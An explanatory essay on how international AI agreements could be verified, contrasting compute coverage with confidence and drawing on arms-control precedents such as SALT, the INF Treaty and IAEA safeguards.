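# How Much Certainty the Verification of AI Agreements Needs, and How Gaps in Compute Coverage Are Judged

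## What does it mean to verify an AI agreement, and what can be left uncovered?

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), two or more states accept common rules on how they build or use AI systems. The rules might cap the size of the systems anyone may train, require safety tests before release, or bar the use of civilian computing for military work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess one another's compliance. A state can monitor another without its cooperation, using satellites and spies, or the two can cooperate on inspections and monitoring devices.

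How many tools verification needs depends on how visible the conduct is. In *AI Verification*, an article for general readers, Harack (2026) compares checking that a child has brushed its teeth, which takes no special tools, with checking that a nuclear-armed rival is honouring an arms control treaty, for which governments had to build many. Harack and colleagues note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no cooperative checks because states thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup. AI is harder to verify because a satellite can detect a large data centre but cannot show what its computers are calculating.

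### Why states would want to check

Harack groups the reasons for wanting verifiable AI under prosperity, peace and safety. Customers buy more readily from a company that can show that it follows agreed rules. Rivals may find it easier to stay at peace if each has evidence that the other is not using civilian computers for military purposes. Safety rules that bind a whole industry protect everyone from a disaster in somebody else's laboratory, but undetected cheating undoes this benefit and the other two.

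Two rival states may both prefer that neither rushes to build a dangerous system, but each fears holding back while the other goes ahead. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Going ahead looks like the better choice whatever the other side does, so both go ahead and both end up worse off. When an interviewer asked US Vice President Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he replied "I don't know", citing the possibility that China might not pause. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes his reply as a reason for wanting checks. Some dangers make restraint by one state look even worse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a state that secures its own AI so that terrorists cannot use it to obtain weapons of mass destruction. The terrorists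 can turn to another country's AI, so the state has weakened its own industry for little gain.

Two states that expect to deal with each other for years can keep each other in line by threatening to answer cheating with an end to their own cooperation, provided that they notice the cheating and are willing to act on it. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of cross-border risks on which China and the United States can cooperate. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments have so far agreed to continue their talks on AI safety and proposed an alert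 system for AI incidents.

### Prover and verifier

Writers on the subject borrow two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the party, usually a state, that must show it is keeping the agreement, and the *verifier* is the party or body that judges whether it is. Nuclear arms control has used two kinds of verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance as a third party. If private companies own the hardware, a government can still act as prover and bind the companies on its territory.

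In a deal between two states, each is both a prover and a verifier. The United States, for example, would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for China's. It would have to accept at home any intrusion it demanded abroad, which gives both sides a reason not to ask for more certainty than they need.

Harack and colleagues design their schemes for a prover that follows the verification procedures only when it might get caught breaking them. Cryptographers call this a covert adversary. Such a prover could comply for years while looking for gaps.

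### Why the checks fall on chips

AI systems have three main ingredients. Data is the text and other material a system learns from. Algorithms are the code that turns the data into a working system. Compute means both the specialised chips and the calculations they do. People are needed for all three. A treaty could try to control any of these, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that the proposed agreements rely largely on controlling hardware.

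Data and algorithms are harder to track than chips. Anyone can copy data, and a prover can hardly show that no copy exists. An algorithm takes up almost no space and may be a closely guarded secret, so controlling it means controlling the people who know it. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring all those people is probably infeasible. Electricity is easier to measure, but Baker and colleagues prefer chips because electricity has so many other uses.

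Inspectors can count chips and return later to recount them. Few firms can make the best chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

Counting chips also helps with the difficulty of proving a negative. A state can show that it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but this doesn't show that it has no others. If the verifier knows how many chips the state owns, however, it can calculate the most work they could have done. If it then confirms that 95 percent of that possible work went to permitted uses, at most 5 percent can have gone to forbidden ones. This is called *compute accounting*. Secret chip production would make the total wrong, as Harack and colleagues concede, although the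 money and skilled people that a state has put into known chips are no longer available for secret ones.

Tracking compute is a good way to verify an AI agreement only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of it. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, partly because checking anything smaller would mean intruding on weaker machines and even consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the amount of compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall. According to Harack and colleagues, the strongest consumer graphics processors, which people buy for games, are already nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

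### The uncovered fifth

Negotiators therefore have to choose how much hardware an agreement covers, and any choice will leave some out. They could start with the newest AI chips, which numbered a few million in 2025 according to Harack and colleagues, then add older AI chips, and then consumer graphics processors, which would bring the total to a "staggering" number.

The same paper turns this into a thought experiment. Suppose a verification system works with perfect certainty and covers 80 percent of the prover's computing hardware. How worried should the verifier be about the other 20 percent?

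They answer briefly that some kinds of hardware matter more than others. Beyond that they see no short answer, because whether it is reasonable to leave a fifth unseen depends on the political reasons for the agreement. Two states that want to trade AI services under common quality rules could probably accept that gap, but states that each fear the other is building a decisive weapon could not, unless they had reason to think a fifth was too little to build it with. The answer is sound as far as it goes, but it gives negotiators no method for making the judgement.

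The example involves two quantities. *Coverage* is the share of a prover's compute that is subject to verification, here 80 percent. It has to weight chips by performance, because the oldest fifth of the chips may do much less of the work than the newest fifth. *Confidence* is how sure the verifier is about the covered compute. The thought experiment sets it at 100 percent, which no real agreement has reached. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent as a level that a verifier might accept. Harack and colleagues expect that states could adjust their confidence quite finely, because they can turn many hardware-based tools up or down and run independent systems side by side. Checks on staff are much harder to adjust in this way.

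The two quantities can differ. Suppose a prover has a million identical AI chips, and that "high" means 100 percent and "low" means 80 percent.

| Coverage | Confidence | What the verifier knows | Where a violation could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (100%) | High (100%) | All million chips comply | Nowhere |
| Low (80%) | High (100%) | 800,000 chips comply; the monitoring yields nothing about the rest | Only among the 200,000 uncovered chips |
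| High (100%) | Low (80%) | There is a four in five chance that all million chips comply | Anywhere among the million |
| Low (80%) | Low (80%) | There is a four in five chance that 800,000 chips comply; the monitoring yields nothing about the rest | Anywhere, with the 200,000 uncovered chips as the safest place |

The two percentages multiply to 0.8 in both middle rows, but the verifier knows different things in each case. With 80 percent coverage and full confidence, it knows that a violation could involve at most 200,000 chips, but it can't tell from its monitoring how likely one is. With full coverage and 80 percent confidence, it puts the chance of a violation at one in five, and the violation could involve any number of chips up to the full million.

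Monitoring 80 percent of chips can give a much higher or lower chance than 80 percent of catching a cheat, depending on how many chips the prover uses and how it picks them. If the prover ran its forbidden work on a single chip picked at random, the chance would be 80 percent. With two random chips it would be 96 percent, and with hundreds it would be close to certainty. But a prover that knows which chips the verifier watches will use the others, and then even flawless monitoring of 800,000 chips catches nothing. Better sensors in the monitored buildings would not change that. The verifier would have to bring the remaining 200,000 chips into the system, or find some other reason to believe they are harmless.

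The thought experiment also assumes that the total amount of compute is known. A verifier that suspects hidden chips does not know the total, so it cannot calculate what share is covered. Both sides can agree on the 80 percent figure if the missing fifth consists of older chips that the treaty exempts, but if the prover has concealed that fifth, the verifier may believe that coverage is complete.

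### The four checks

Baker and colleagues break verification down in a way that shows where coverage enters. In their scheme, organisations with large amounts of compute first declare what they own and what they use it for, through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier then tests whether the declarations are correct and complete. Every large-scale use of compute is either declared or undeclared, and each can go wrong in two ways, which makes four things to check:

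1. **The prover reports its declared uses truthfully.** A prover might claim to have trained one AI system when its chips in fact trained another.
2. **The declared uses obey the rules.** A report can be honest and still describe a breach. A prover might openly list training data that contains forbidden biological sequences and hope that nobody looks closely.
3. **The declared chips have no unreported uses.** Here compute accounting does its work, by comparing the reported uses with the total that the chips could have done.
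4. **There are no undeclared chips.** The verifier has to rule out extra machines inside known data centres, separate secret sites, and large collections of chips scattered over many places.

If all four hold, no large-scale use of compute can have broken the rules, because every such use falls under one of them.

Only the search for undeclared chips concerns coverage. The other checks deal with hardware the verifier already knows about, and doing them well raises confidence. Checks for unreported uses of known chips belong to this second group, though they are easy to misclassify because the uses are also undeclared.

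A prover that wants to cheat needs to get past only one check, and Baker and colleagues reason that it will choose the one least likely to catch it. Suppose the search for undeclared chips would expose a violation 30 percent of the time, and each of the other checks 95 percent of the time. The chance of catching this prover is then about 30 percent, even if the other checks are made perfect. Baker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the weakest spot may be too expensive to exploit, as a secret data centre could well be. A prover could also commit small violations under several checks that add up to a large one. They suggest guarding against this with a margin, such as setting the threshold for each part of the scheme at half the threshold for the whole.

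Much of the technical work so far raises confidence about the compute that is already covered. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that takes a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that a verifier can later test whether the reported work accounts for the traffic. They use the four-part scheme, aim to detect false reports and unreported uses, and leave undeclared compute out of scope. Their device could make a verifier far surer about the 80 percent, but it would provide no information about the other 20 percent.

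Koopmanschap and Barten found the same imbalance when they sorted the measures in eight proposals. The proposals gave more attention to monitoring known chips than to bringing all chips under monitoring, and two listed no measure for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that without a way to find hidden sites, a verifier monitors only the compute that others choose to disclose. They don't urge researchers to concentrate on the search, because progress there may be harder to make.

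Uncovered compute includes undeclared compute, which the prover was obliged to report and did not, as well as hardware that the treaty exempts or that a gradual rollout has not yet reached. Even a perfect search for undeclared compute would therefore leave some hardware uncovered. A verifier may know exactly how much hardware is exempt or awaiting rollout without knowing what it is running.

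## Why is perfect verification rarely achievable?

Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz conceded in testimony that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles. Some obstacles to perfect verification apply to almost any agreement, and others come from how AI chips work.

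### Proving a negative

A state can prove that it has a capability by using it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. Harack and colleagues remark that the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. To be sure that a state has no hidden data centre, inspectors would have to look everywhere one could be. The same problem applies to people and laws. A state can document what one research team did without showing that there is no second team, and publish its laws without showing that no secret order overrides them.

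Verifiers test what the prover declares and also search for what it has left out. Each search that finds nothing makes a hidden site less likely, but never rules it out. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden data centre, and a search would find it 70 percent of the time if it existed. After an empty search the chance falls to about 3 percent, and after a second, independent one to about 1 percent. If the second search has the same blind spots as the first, it lowers the chance by much less.

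Spying can help, but a government that learns of a hidden site from a spy may keep quiet to protect that source. Harack and colleagues also doubt that intelligence would be reliable enough, or that both sides would have good enough intelligence, to verify an agreement by this means alone.

Iraq shows how dangerous it can be when a state has not proved that it lacks banned weapons. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the United States continued to believe they existed until it invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American intelligence agencies based this belief almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so the agencies expected to find little evidence whether or not the programmes existed, and finding little did not reassure them.

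Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have proved that Iraq's weapons were gone, though some scholars conclude that this was never possible. Inspectors could in principle have watched every possible facility for a small fraction of what the war cost, and an American-led team did establish after the invasion that the weapons were gone. Coe and Vaynman say the obstacle was Iraq's refusal to accept the inspections needed for proof.

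### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspectors even though it had no weapons to hide. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so anyone who investigated it thoroughly would learn how to get past his guards. American officials, largely unaware of this fear, took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

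Coe and Vaynman build a general theory on cases like this. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the verifier would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Their model expresses the floor as an inequality. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, a prover will comply when

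[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds before the verifier can react, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war. The verifier can offer this value as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the prover is if it succeeds than if the verifier catches and punishes it, and k is what the effort costs. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. That chance includes λ because a successful effort also becomes known and ends the deal.

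With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, monitoring must catch a secret effort at least a third of the time if the effort has a 10 percent chance of quick success. If that chance doubles to 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to about 88 percent. In the model, the required rate never reaches 100 percent, because the prover does better under the deal than without it. States can therefore do without perfect verification, but they may still be unable to agree on a level that is both sufficient and safe.

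How much verification is achievable depends on what else inspectors would see. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place close to other secrets. Producing the material for nuclear bombs requires a few large plants. Turning that material into weapons is a small job that a state could do at many military bases, so a ban on it would need far more intrusive inspections.

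AI has several of the features that make the conflict severe. A permitted training run and a forbidden one can use the same chips in the same building, so the verifier has to learn something about the calculations being run. Those calculations involve a company's most valuable property, above all its *model weights*, the numbers an AI system acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights effectively copies the system. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of how chips are used much more sensitive than declarations of who owns them, because only declarations of use contain weights and training code.

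Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces dependent on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all the chips are. Baker and colleagues are less worried, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing small data centres inside shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the hardware once, and the prover could then move the container to a secret place while sensors kept reporting on it. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, partly because the sensor data might reveal the location.

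In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine the broader difficulty states face in limiting military technology while keeping its civilian uses. Harack and colleagues list the article among works that judged AI verification politically infeasible, and object that these works did not consider privacy-protecting technology. With *confidential computing*, for example, the prover's model and the verifier's tests could run on the same machine without either side seeing the other's data. The machine would output only a short result, such as pass or fail.

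If it worked, this would allow considerably more thorough verification. Coe and Vaynman describe a human equivalent, a third-party monitor that reveals only whether a state is complying, and warn that each side must trust the monitor to be impartial and free of spies. Each side would need to trust a machine in the same way. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break into current versions of confidential computing. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact mathematically without revealing the data behind it, would require less trust in hardware, but Harack and colleagues find that these proofs take too much computation to use at scale.

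### Estimating a chip's work from outside

Even a cooperative prover's chips are hard to measure. Compute accounting requires estimating the total work the chips could have done. Verifiers can attach external sensors, such as power meters, to avoid relying on the chips' own reports, but no simple formula converts a power reading into a number of calculations. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's *utilisation*, the share of its theoretical maximum that it achieves, can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and the programmers' skill.

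The verifier could count the hours the chips were active and assume that the prover used them efficiently. Suppose a data centre logs 10 million chip-hours in a few months, and the declared work would take 4 million at full theoretical speed. At 40 percent utilisation, the declared work would take all 10 million chip-hours. At 50 percent, it would take only 8 million, leaving a fifth unexplained.

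The check then depends on the utilisation the verifier assumes. If it assumes 40 percent and the prover's engineers secretly achieve 50 percent, the prover can use a fifth of the data centre for undeclared work while its declared work still appears to account for all the compute. If it assumes 50 percent and an honest prover manages only 40 percent, the verifier will wrongly suspect a violation. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high utilisation, which makes cheating difficult, and to reduce false alarms by helping honest provers reach the assumed level. That would mean giving technical help to a rival, perhaps in exchange for payment, but they think the rival's gains would be limited because developers commonly reach about 50 percent in training already.

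A verifier could also estimate the number of calculations from the electricity the chips use. This requires knowing how much work a chip does per unit of energy, which changes with the task, the temperature and the wear on the hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because redoing them can be faster than fetching stored results. The verifier has to distinguish these repeats from new work, or the prover could pass off forbidden calculations as repeats.

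The remaining option Baker and colleagues give is to compare how power use or data traffic varies over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. This could expose a change of method that the other estimates miss. Researchers do not yet know whether a prover could imitate the expected pattern while doing less of the declared work.

More sensors would reduce the error, but Baker and colleagues think that a small margin of error might require one for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be far cheaper but less precise. They conclude that external devices best suit agreements in which a relatively small fraction of undeclared compute use matters little.

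A small percentage error could conceal a large-scale violation if the prover has many chips. For a prover with a million chips, a 5 percent error is 50,000 chips, and a violation involving only thousands would already count as large-scale. Baker and colleagues expect the tolerable margin of error to shrink as the number of chips grows and AI systems need less compute to reach a given ability. They therefore see external sensors mainly as tools for the early years of an agreement, though better defences against AI misuse could keep them useful for longer.

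### Money and lead time

Security features built into the chips could give more precise results, but existing chips may not be secure enough and might need replacing. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, by one estimate, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing that many with H100s, a high-end Nvidia model, at $120 billion, or $30,000 each.

Coe and Vaynman find that the cost of monitoring is generally negligible compared with the cost of arming. They put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, so even $120 billion for monitoring would be less than 5 percent of one year's total. If two states feared each other's AI as they fear each other's armies, cost alone would probably not stop them from monitoring an agreement.

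Harack and colleagues estimate that serious work on verifying AI regulation would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps several years, before full-scale checks could start. Adding new features to chips would take at least a few years, because manufacturers must produce the new chips, which must then replace the old ones. The verifier would also want proof that nobody had tampered with the designs, which would require access to some of the chip industry's most closely guarded secrets. States that wanted an agreement during a crisis would therefore have to begin with weaker tools.

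Checks that rely on people could start sooner. Verifiers could interview employees and give them a safe way to report violations. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, according to Baker and colleagues, so a violation would have many potential witnesses. But Baker and colleagues can't say how well this would work against a state that chose loyal staff and limited what each of them knew.

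### Inspectors inside the laboratories

If hardware is slow to build and sensors are imprecise, states could send inspectors instead. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff and use AI systems to search the records for signs of a violation.

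This would need no new technology, because AI companies already keep extensive records. According to AI Frontiers, most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that conduct AI research by themselves, or limits on further training after a model's initial training. Governments could use the time gained to develop more sophisticated checks.

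The proposal is strong for known laboratories. An inspector who can read the job records, examine the code and question the engineers has much less need to infer a chip's work from its power use. A false declaration would have to be consistent with the messages, logs and testimony of many people. Still, the inspectors would depend on monitoring systems that the companies run. A state determined to cheat could pressure the companies to falsify records, so inspectors would need independent ways to check them, perhaps including the sensors that the proposal is meant to avoid.

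AI Frontiers addresses the objection that no government would expose its companies in this way by arguing that the secrets already leak. Researchers change employers and publish their work, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. Harack and colleagues accept the underlying principle that an inspection does the prover no further harm if spies have already revealed everything it would reveal.

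But the leaks would have to be nearly complete for inspections to reveal little more. If the United States could already see everything inside Chinese laboratories, it would know whether they were complying without sending inspectors. Inspectors are useful because they would see more than spies do, and the prover would be giving up that additional information. A spy may steal a training method once, at some risk, while an inspector with permanent access could follow every improvement as it happened. Leaks do reduce the harm from inspection, perhaps by a lot for two companies at a similar level, but a company well ahead of its rivals would still have much to lose.

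AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. This is an imperfect precedent, because reading a laboratory's code reveals how its systems work, while counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to build one. The INF Treaty negotiations are a closer parallel. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided that it could not accept its own proposal. Arms control supporters worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". American negotiators turned to a narrower plan, with access to a single production facility and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

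A shared scare could make governments more willing to open their laboratories, as AI Frontiers expects. In Coe and Vaynman's model, it would increase S, the value that both sides lose if the deal collapses. In the earlier example with a 10 percent chance of quick success, doubling S from 10 to 20 lowers the necessary detection rate from a third to a ninth. But a less intrusive system might then be enough, which would weaken the case for opening the whole laboratory. Companies that work for the armed forces would still be the hardest to open, because their military secrets are kept alongside the research that inspectors need to see.

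Inspectors also cannot visit a laboratory they do not know exists. They might notice that leading researchers had disappeared from known laboratories, but AI Frontiers relies mainly on counting chips to detect hidden projects. Manufacturers would hand over their production and sales records, and verifiers would compare these with the chips at declared sites, using satellite images and electricity data as a further check. AI Frontiers is confident that the two governments could establish how many chips exist. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about locating them all. They favour tracking chips from the factory onwards, but regard those already in circulation as a challenge because verifiers would have to reconstruct who owns them and where they went.

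## What standard of certainty have arms control agreements required?

States have signed arms control agreements without perfect verification. The United States stated the standard it required most openly. American officials asked whether they would detect a *militarily significant* violation, meaning one large enough to affect the balance of power, in time to respond. They called verification that met this test "adequate" in the 1970s and "effective" in the 1980s.

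The Soviet Union never published a minimum standard for verification. Its public concern was the maximum amount of inspection it would tolerate, as Allan Krass explained in *The politics of verification* (1985), a chapter of his book *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* In the preface, the book's publisher, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, asked "what scale of evasion would be militarily significant?"

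### Adequate verification

The word "adequate" comes from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons between 1969 and 1979. President Nixon used it in his instructions to the American negotiators, and Congress wrote it into law in 1977. The House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification counted as adequate if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed "a significant military risk" or affected the strategic balance, and would detect it early enough for an effective response.

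*SALT II: Verification*, a paper in the CIA's online archive that defends American monitoring of the 1979 treaty, defines verification as adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. This standard can be easier for the verifier to meet, because even a prover that would probably escape detection may decide that the risk is too great.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown testified that the Soviet Union faced a "double bind". Cheating too small to be detected would gain it nothing of military value and still carry a political risk. If it cheated enough to matter, the United States would notice in time to act.

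Brown's argument works only if cheating would be detected before it became significant. Suppose it would take 100 hidden missiles to affect the balance, and American intelligence would reliably notice 50. The Soviet Union then could not cheat usefully without being caught. But if intelligence would notice only 200, the Soviet Union could hide 150 and gain an advantage. The argument was persuasive for SALT because both arsenals were so large that a state would have needed a big secret programme to change the balance.

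Large arsenals also led to definitions of adequate verification that were hard to defend in public. Krass describes a proposal for a ban on producing nuclear weapons material. The proposal counted verification as adequate if there was a reasonable chance of detecting secret production of more than 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. A state could therefore have made 1 percent a year with little fear of detection, and 1 percent of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Another 1,000 weapons might not have upset the strategic balance, but Brown predicted that a president who called such verification adequate would make the front page of the *New York Times*.

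The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed four considerations for deciding when verification is adequate: how friendly or hostile the states are, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the other side could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. The same gap in verification could therefore be acceptable in one treaty but not in another. Krass found the list too general to guide policy, since it doesn't help anyone decide how much risk a particular benefit justifies.

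Negotiators also met the standard by limiting things they could see. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the first SALT agreement limited missile launchers, rather than missiles or warheads, partly because of what each side could monitor. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that satellites could detect launchers, but counting warheads would have required on-site inspections that Moscow refused. But one launcher could hold a missile with several warheads, so the number of launchers was an imperfect measure of the threat.

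### Effective verification

The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation describes this as a stricter test that emphasized on-site inspection. Eugene Rostow, the administration's first director of arms control, announced that the United States would first decide which limits were strategically significant and then work out how to verify them, even if satellites were not enough. He said it would also seek provisions that detected real threats in time and made ambiguous situations less likely.

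Rostow kept the 1970s test and added a demand for clarity. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the Congressional Research Service describes the same core test, reporting that the United States has considered treaties effectively verifiable if it was confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat.

The change of word matters more in practice than Krass allowed when he dismissed it as "little more than a semantic and symbolic device". An official who accepts some ambiguity can limit launchers and rely on satellites, but settling ambiguous cases requires inspectors, data exchanges and other cooperation from the prover. Krass did recognize that if negotiators accepted only agreements they could verify without ambiguity, they would have to give up valuable ones, such as a ban on chemical weapons.

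He traced much of the American debate to three schools of thought. Members of the *substantive* school cared about violations that would alter the military balance. *Legalists* considered every violation important, because a state that got away with small breaches might try larger ones. Members of the *metaphysical* school wanted proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating. One of them offered this theorem: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The theorem is true by definition, so no inspection could refute it.

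Krass favoured the substantive approach. Legalists need monitoring so sensitive that it raises more false alarms, and nobody can satisfy the metaphysical demand. But the substantive approach requires agreement on what is militarily significant. Americans disagreed about this because they disagreed about what nuclear weapons were for, and measuring Soviet missiles could not settle that question. Those who thought the weapons served mainly to deter a nuclear attack could tolerate quite large Soviet gains, provided the United States could still retaliate, while those who thought superiority brought political power worried about small gains too.

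### The INF Treaty: banning a whole class

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit, because a single missile found after the deadline for destroying them proves a violation, while under a limit of 100 missiles inspectors would have to count them all. A ban also rules out flight tests and training, without which a hidden force would become less reliable over the years.

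Harack and colleagues attribute the treaty's "rather high certainty" to years of nuanced negotiation and a tight focus on a specific kind of activity. The work was difficult partly because some banned missiles closely resembled permitted ones. Inspectors checked declared bases and watched the two sides destroy their missiles, which gave high confidence about declared sites. They could not search the whole of either country, but the treaty rested on a judgement that a few hidden missiles would matter little, since the two arsenals still contained thousands of long-range warheads.

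### The IAEA: a quantity, a deadline and a probability

A ban on all nuclear material would end nuclear power, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to check that states do not divert material from permitted uses. It judges how much missing material would be serious using the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets this at 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains the chain reaction) for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. These quantities allow for material lost during bomb manufacture.

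The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

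These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They inform the IAEA's detection deadlines, which Lyman (2005) sets out in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for material in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. It can relax these deadlines for states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Even the strictest deadline may be too late for plutonium metal, since a well-prepared state could finish the bomb parts in ten days.

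The third number is the probability of detection. The IAEA commonly has inspectors check enough items to have a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of finding a diversion. It generally keeps the chance of a false alarm at around 1 percent. It also sets targets for individual states, based on how each could obtain material for a bomb.

An advisory group proposed the original numbers in 1977 and, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, carefully described them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The paper argues that the significant quantities should be about one-eighth as large, which for plutonium would be 1 kg. At 1 kg per bomb, a diversion just short of the present 8 kg threshold could supply seven bombs. The IAEA's threshold is therefore open to dispute, but it gives inspectors a definite quantity to look for.

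### When 1 percent is ten bombs

The IAEA has most trouble meeting its goals at *bulk-handling plants*, where nuclear material is a liquid or powder. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they have to measure liquids and powders, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent when it balances the accounts of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to handle roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and 1 percent of that is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

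A thief could take much more than 80 kg before inspectors could be sure of it. They compare the plutonium they find with the amount in the records, and raise an alarm if the shortfall is too big for measurement error to explain. Suppose they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, with a standard deviation of 80 kg, the alarm must be set at a shortfall of about 132 kg. To have a 95 percent chance of triggering it, the thief would have to take about 263 kg:

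minimum reliably detectable loss = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

The factor 3.29 is the sum of two margins of about 1.645 standard deviations each, one to guard against false alarms and the other to guard against missing a real loss. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this formula in 1990 and obtained 246 kg for Rokkasho, more than 30 significant quantities.

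Smaller diversions are very unlikely to trigger the alarm. Taking 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 6 percent, and taking 80 kg would raise it to about 26 percent. To detect the loss of 8 kg reliably from the annual accounts alone, inspectors would have to cut the measurement error from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent.

They could also balance the accounts more often. With monthly inventories and the same percentage error, the smallest reliably detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg. This is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could take a little each month. The IAEA therefore also looks for trends in the shortfalls over several periods.

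The IAEA's main response, however, is to add checks that do not depend on weighing plutonium. It seals containers and installs cameras and radiation detectors that run without an inspector present. A camera can show that somebody moved a container through the wrong door, even if nobody knows exactly how much plutonium was inside. At plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the rules also allow the IAEA enough inspection to follow key operations continuously.

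These checks make it harder to remove plutonium unseen, but they do not replace measurement. A seal may break by accident, and the IAEA ultimately resolves such anomalies by verifying the material itself. At a bulk-handling plant, that verification can be subject to the original measurement error. The IAEA acknowledges that accounting has a low probability of detecting a diversion when a plant's inventory or throughput is very large.

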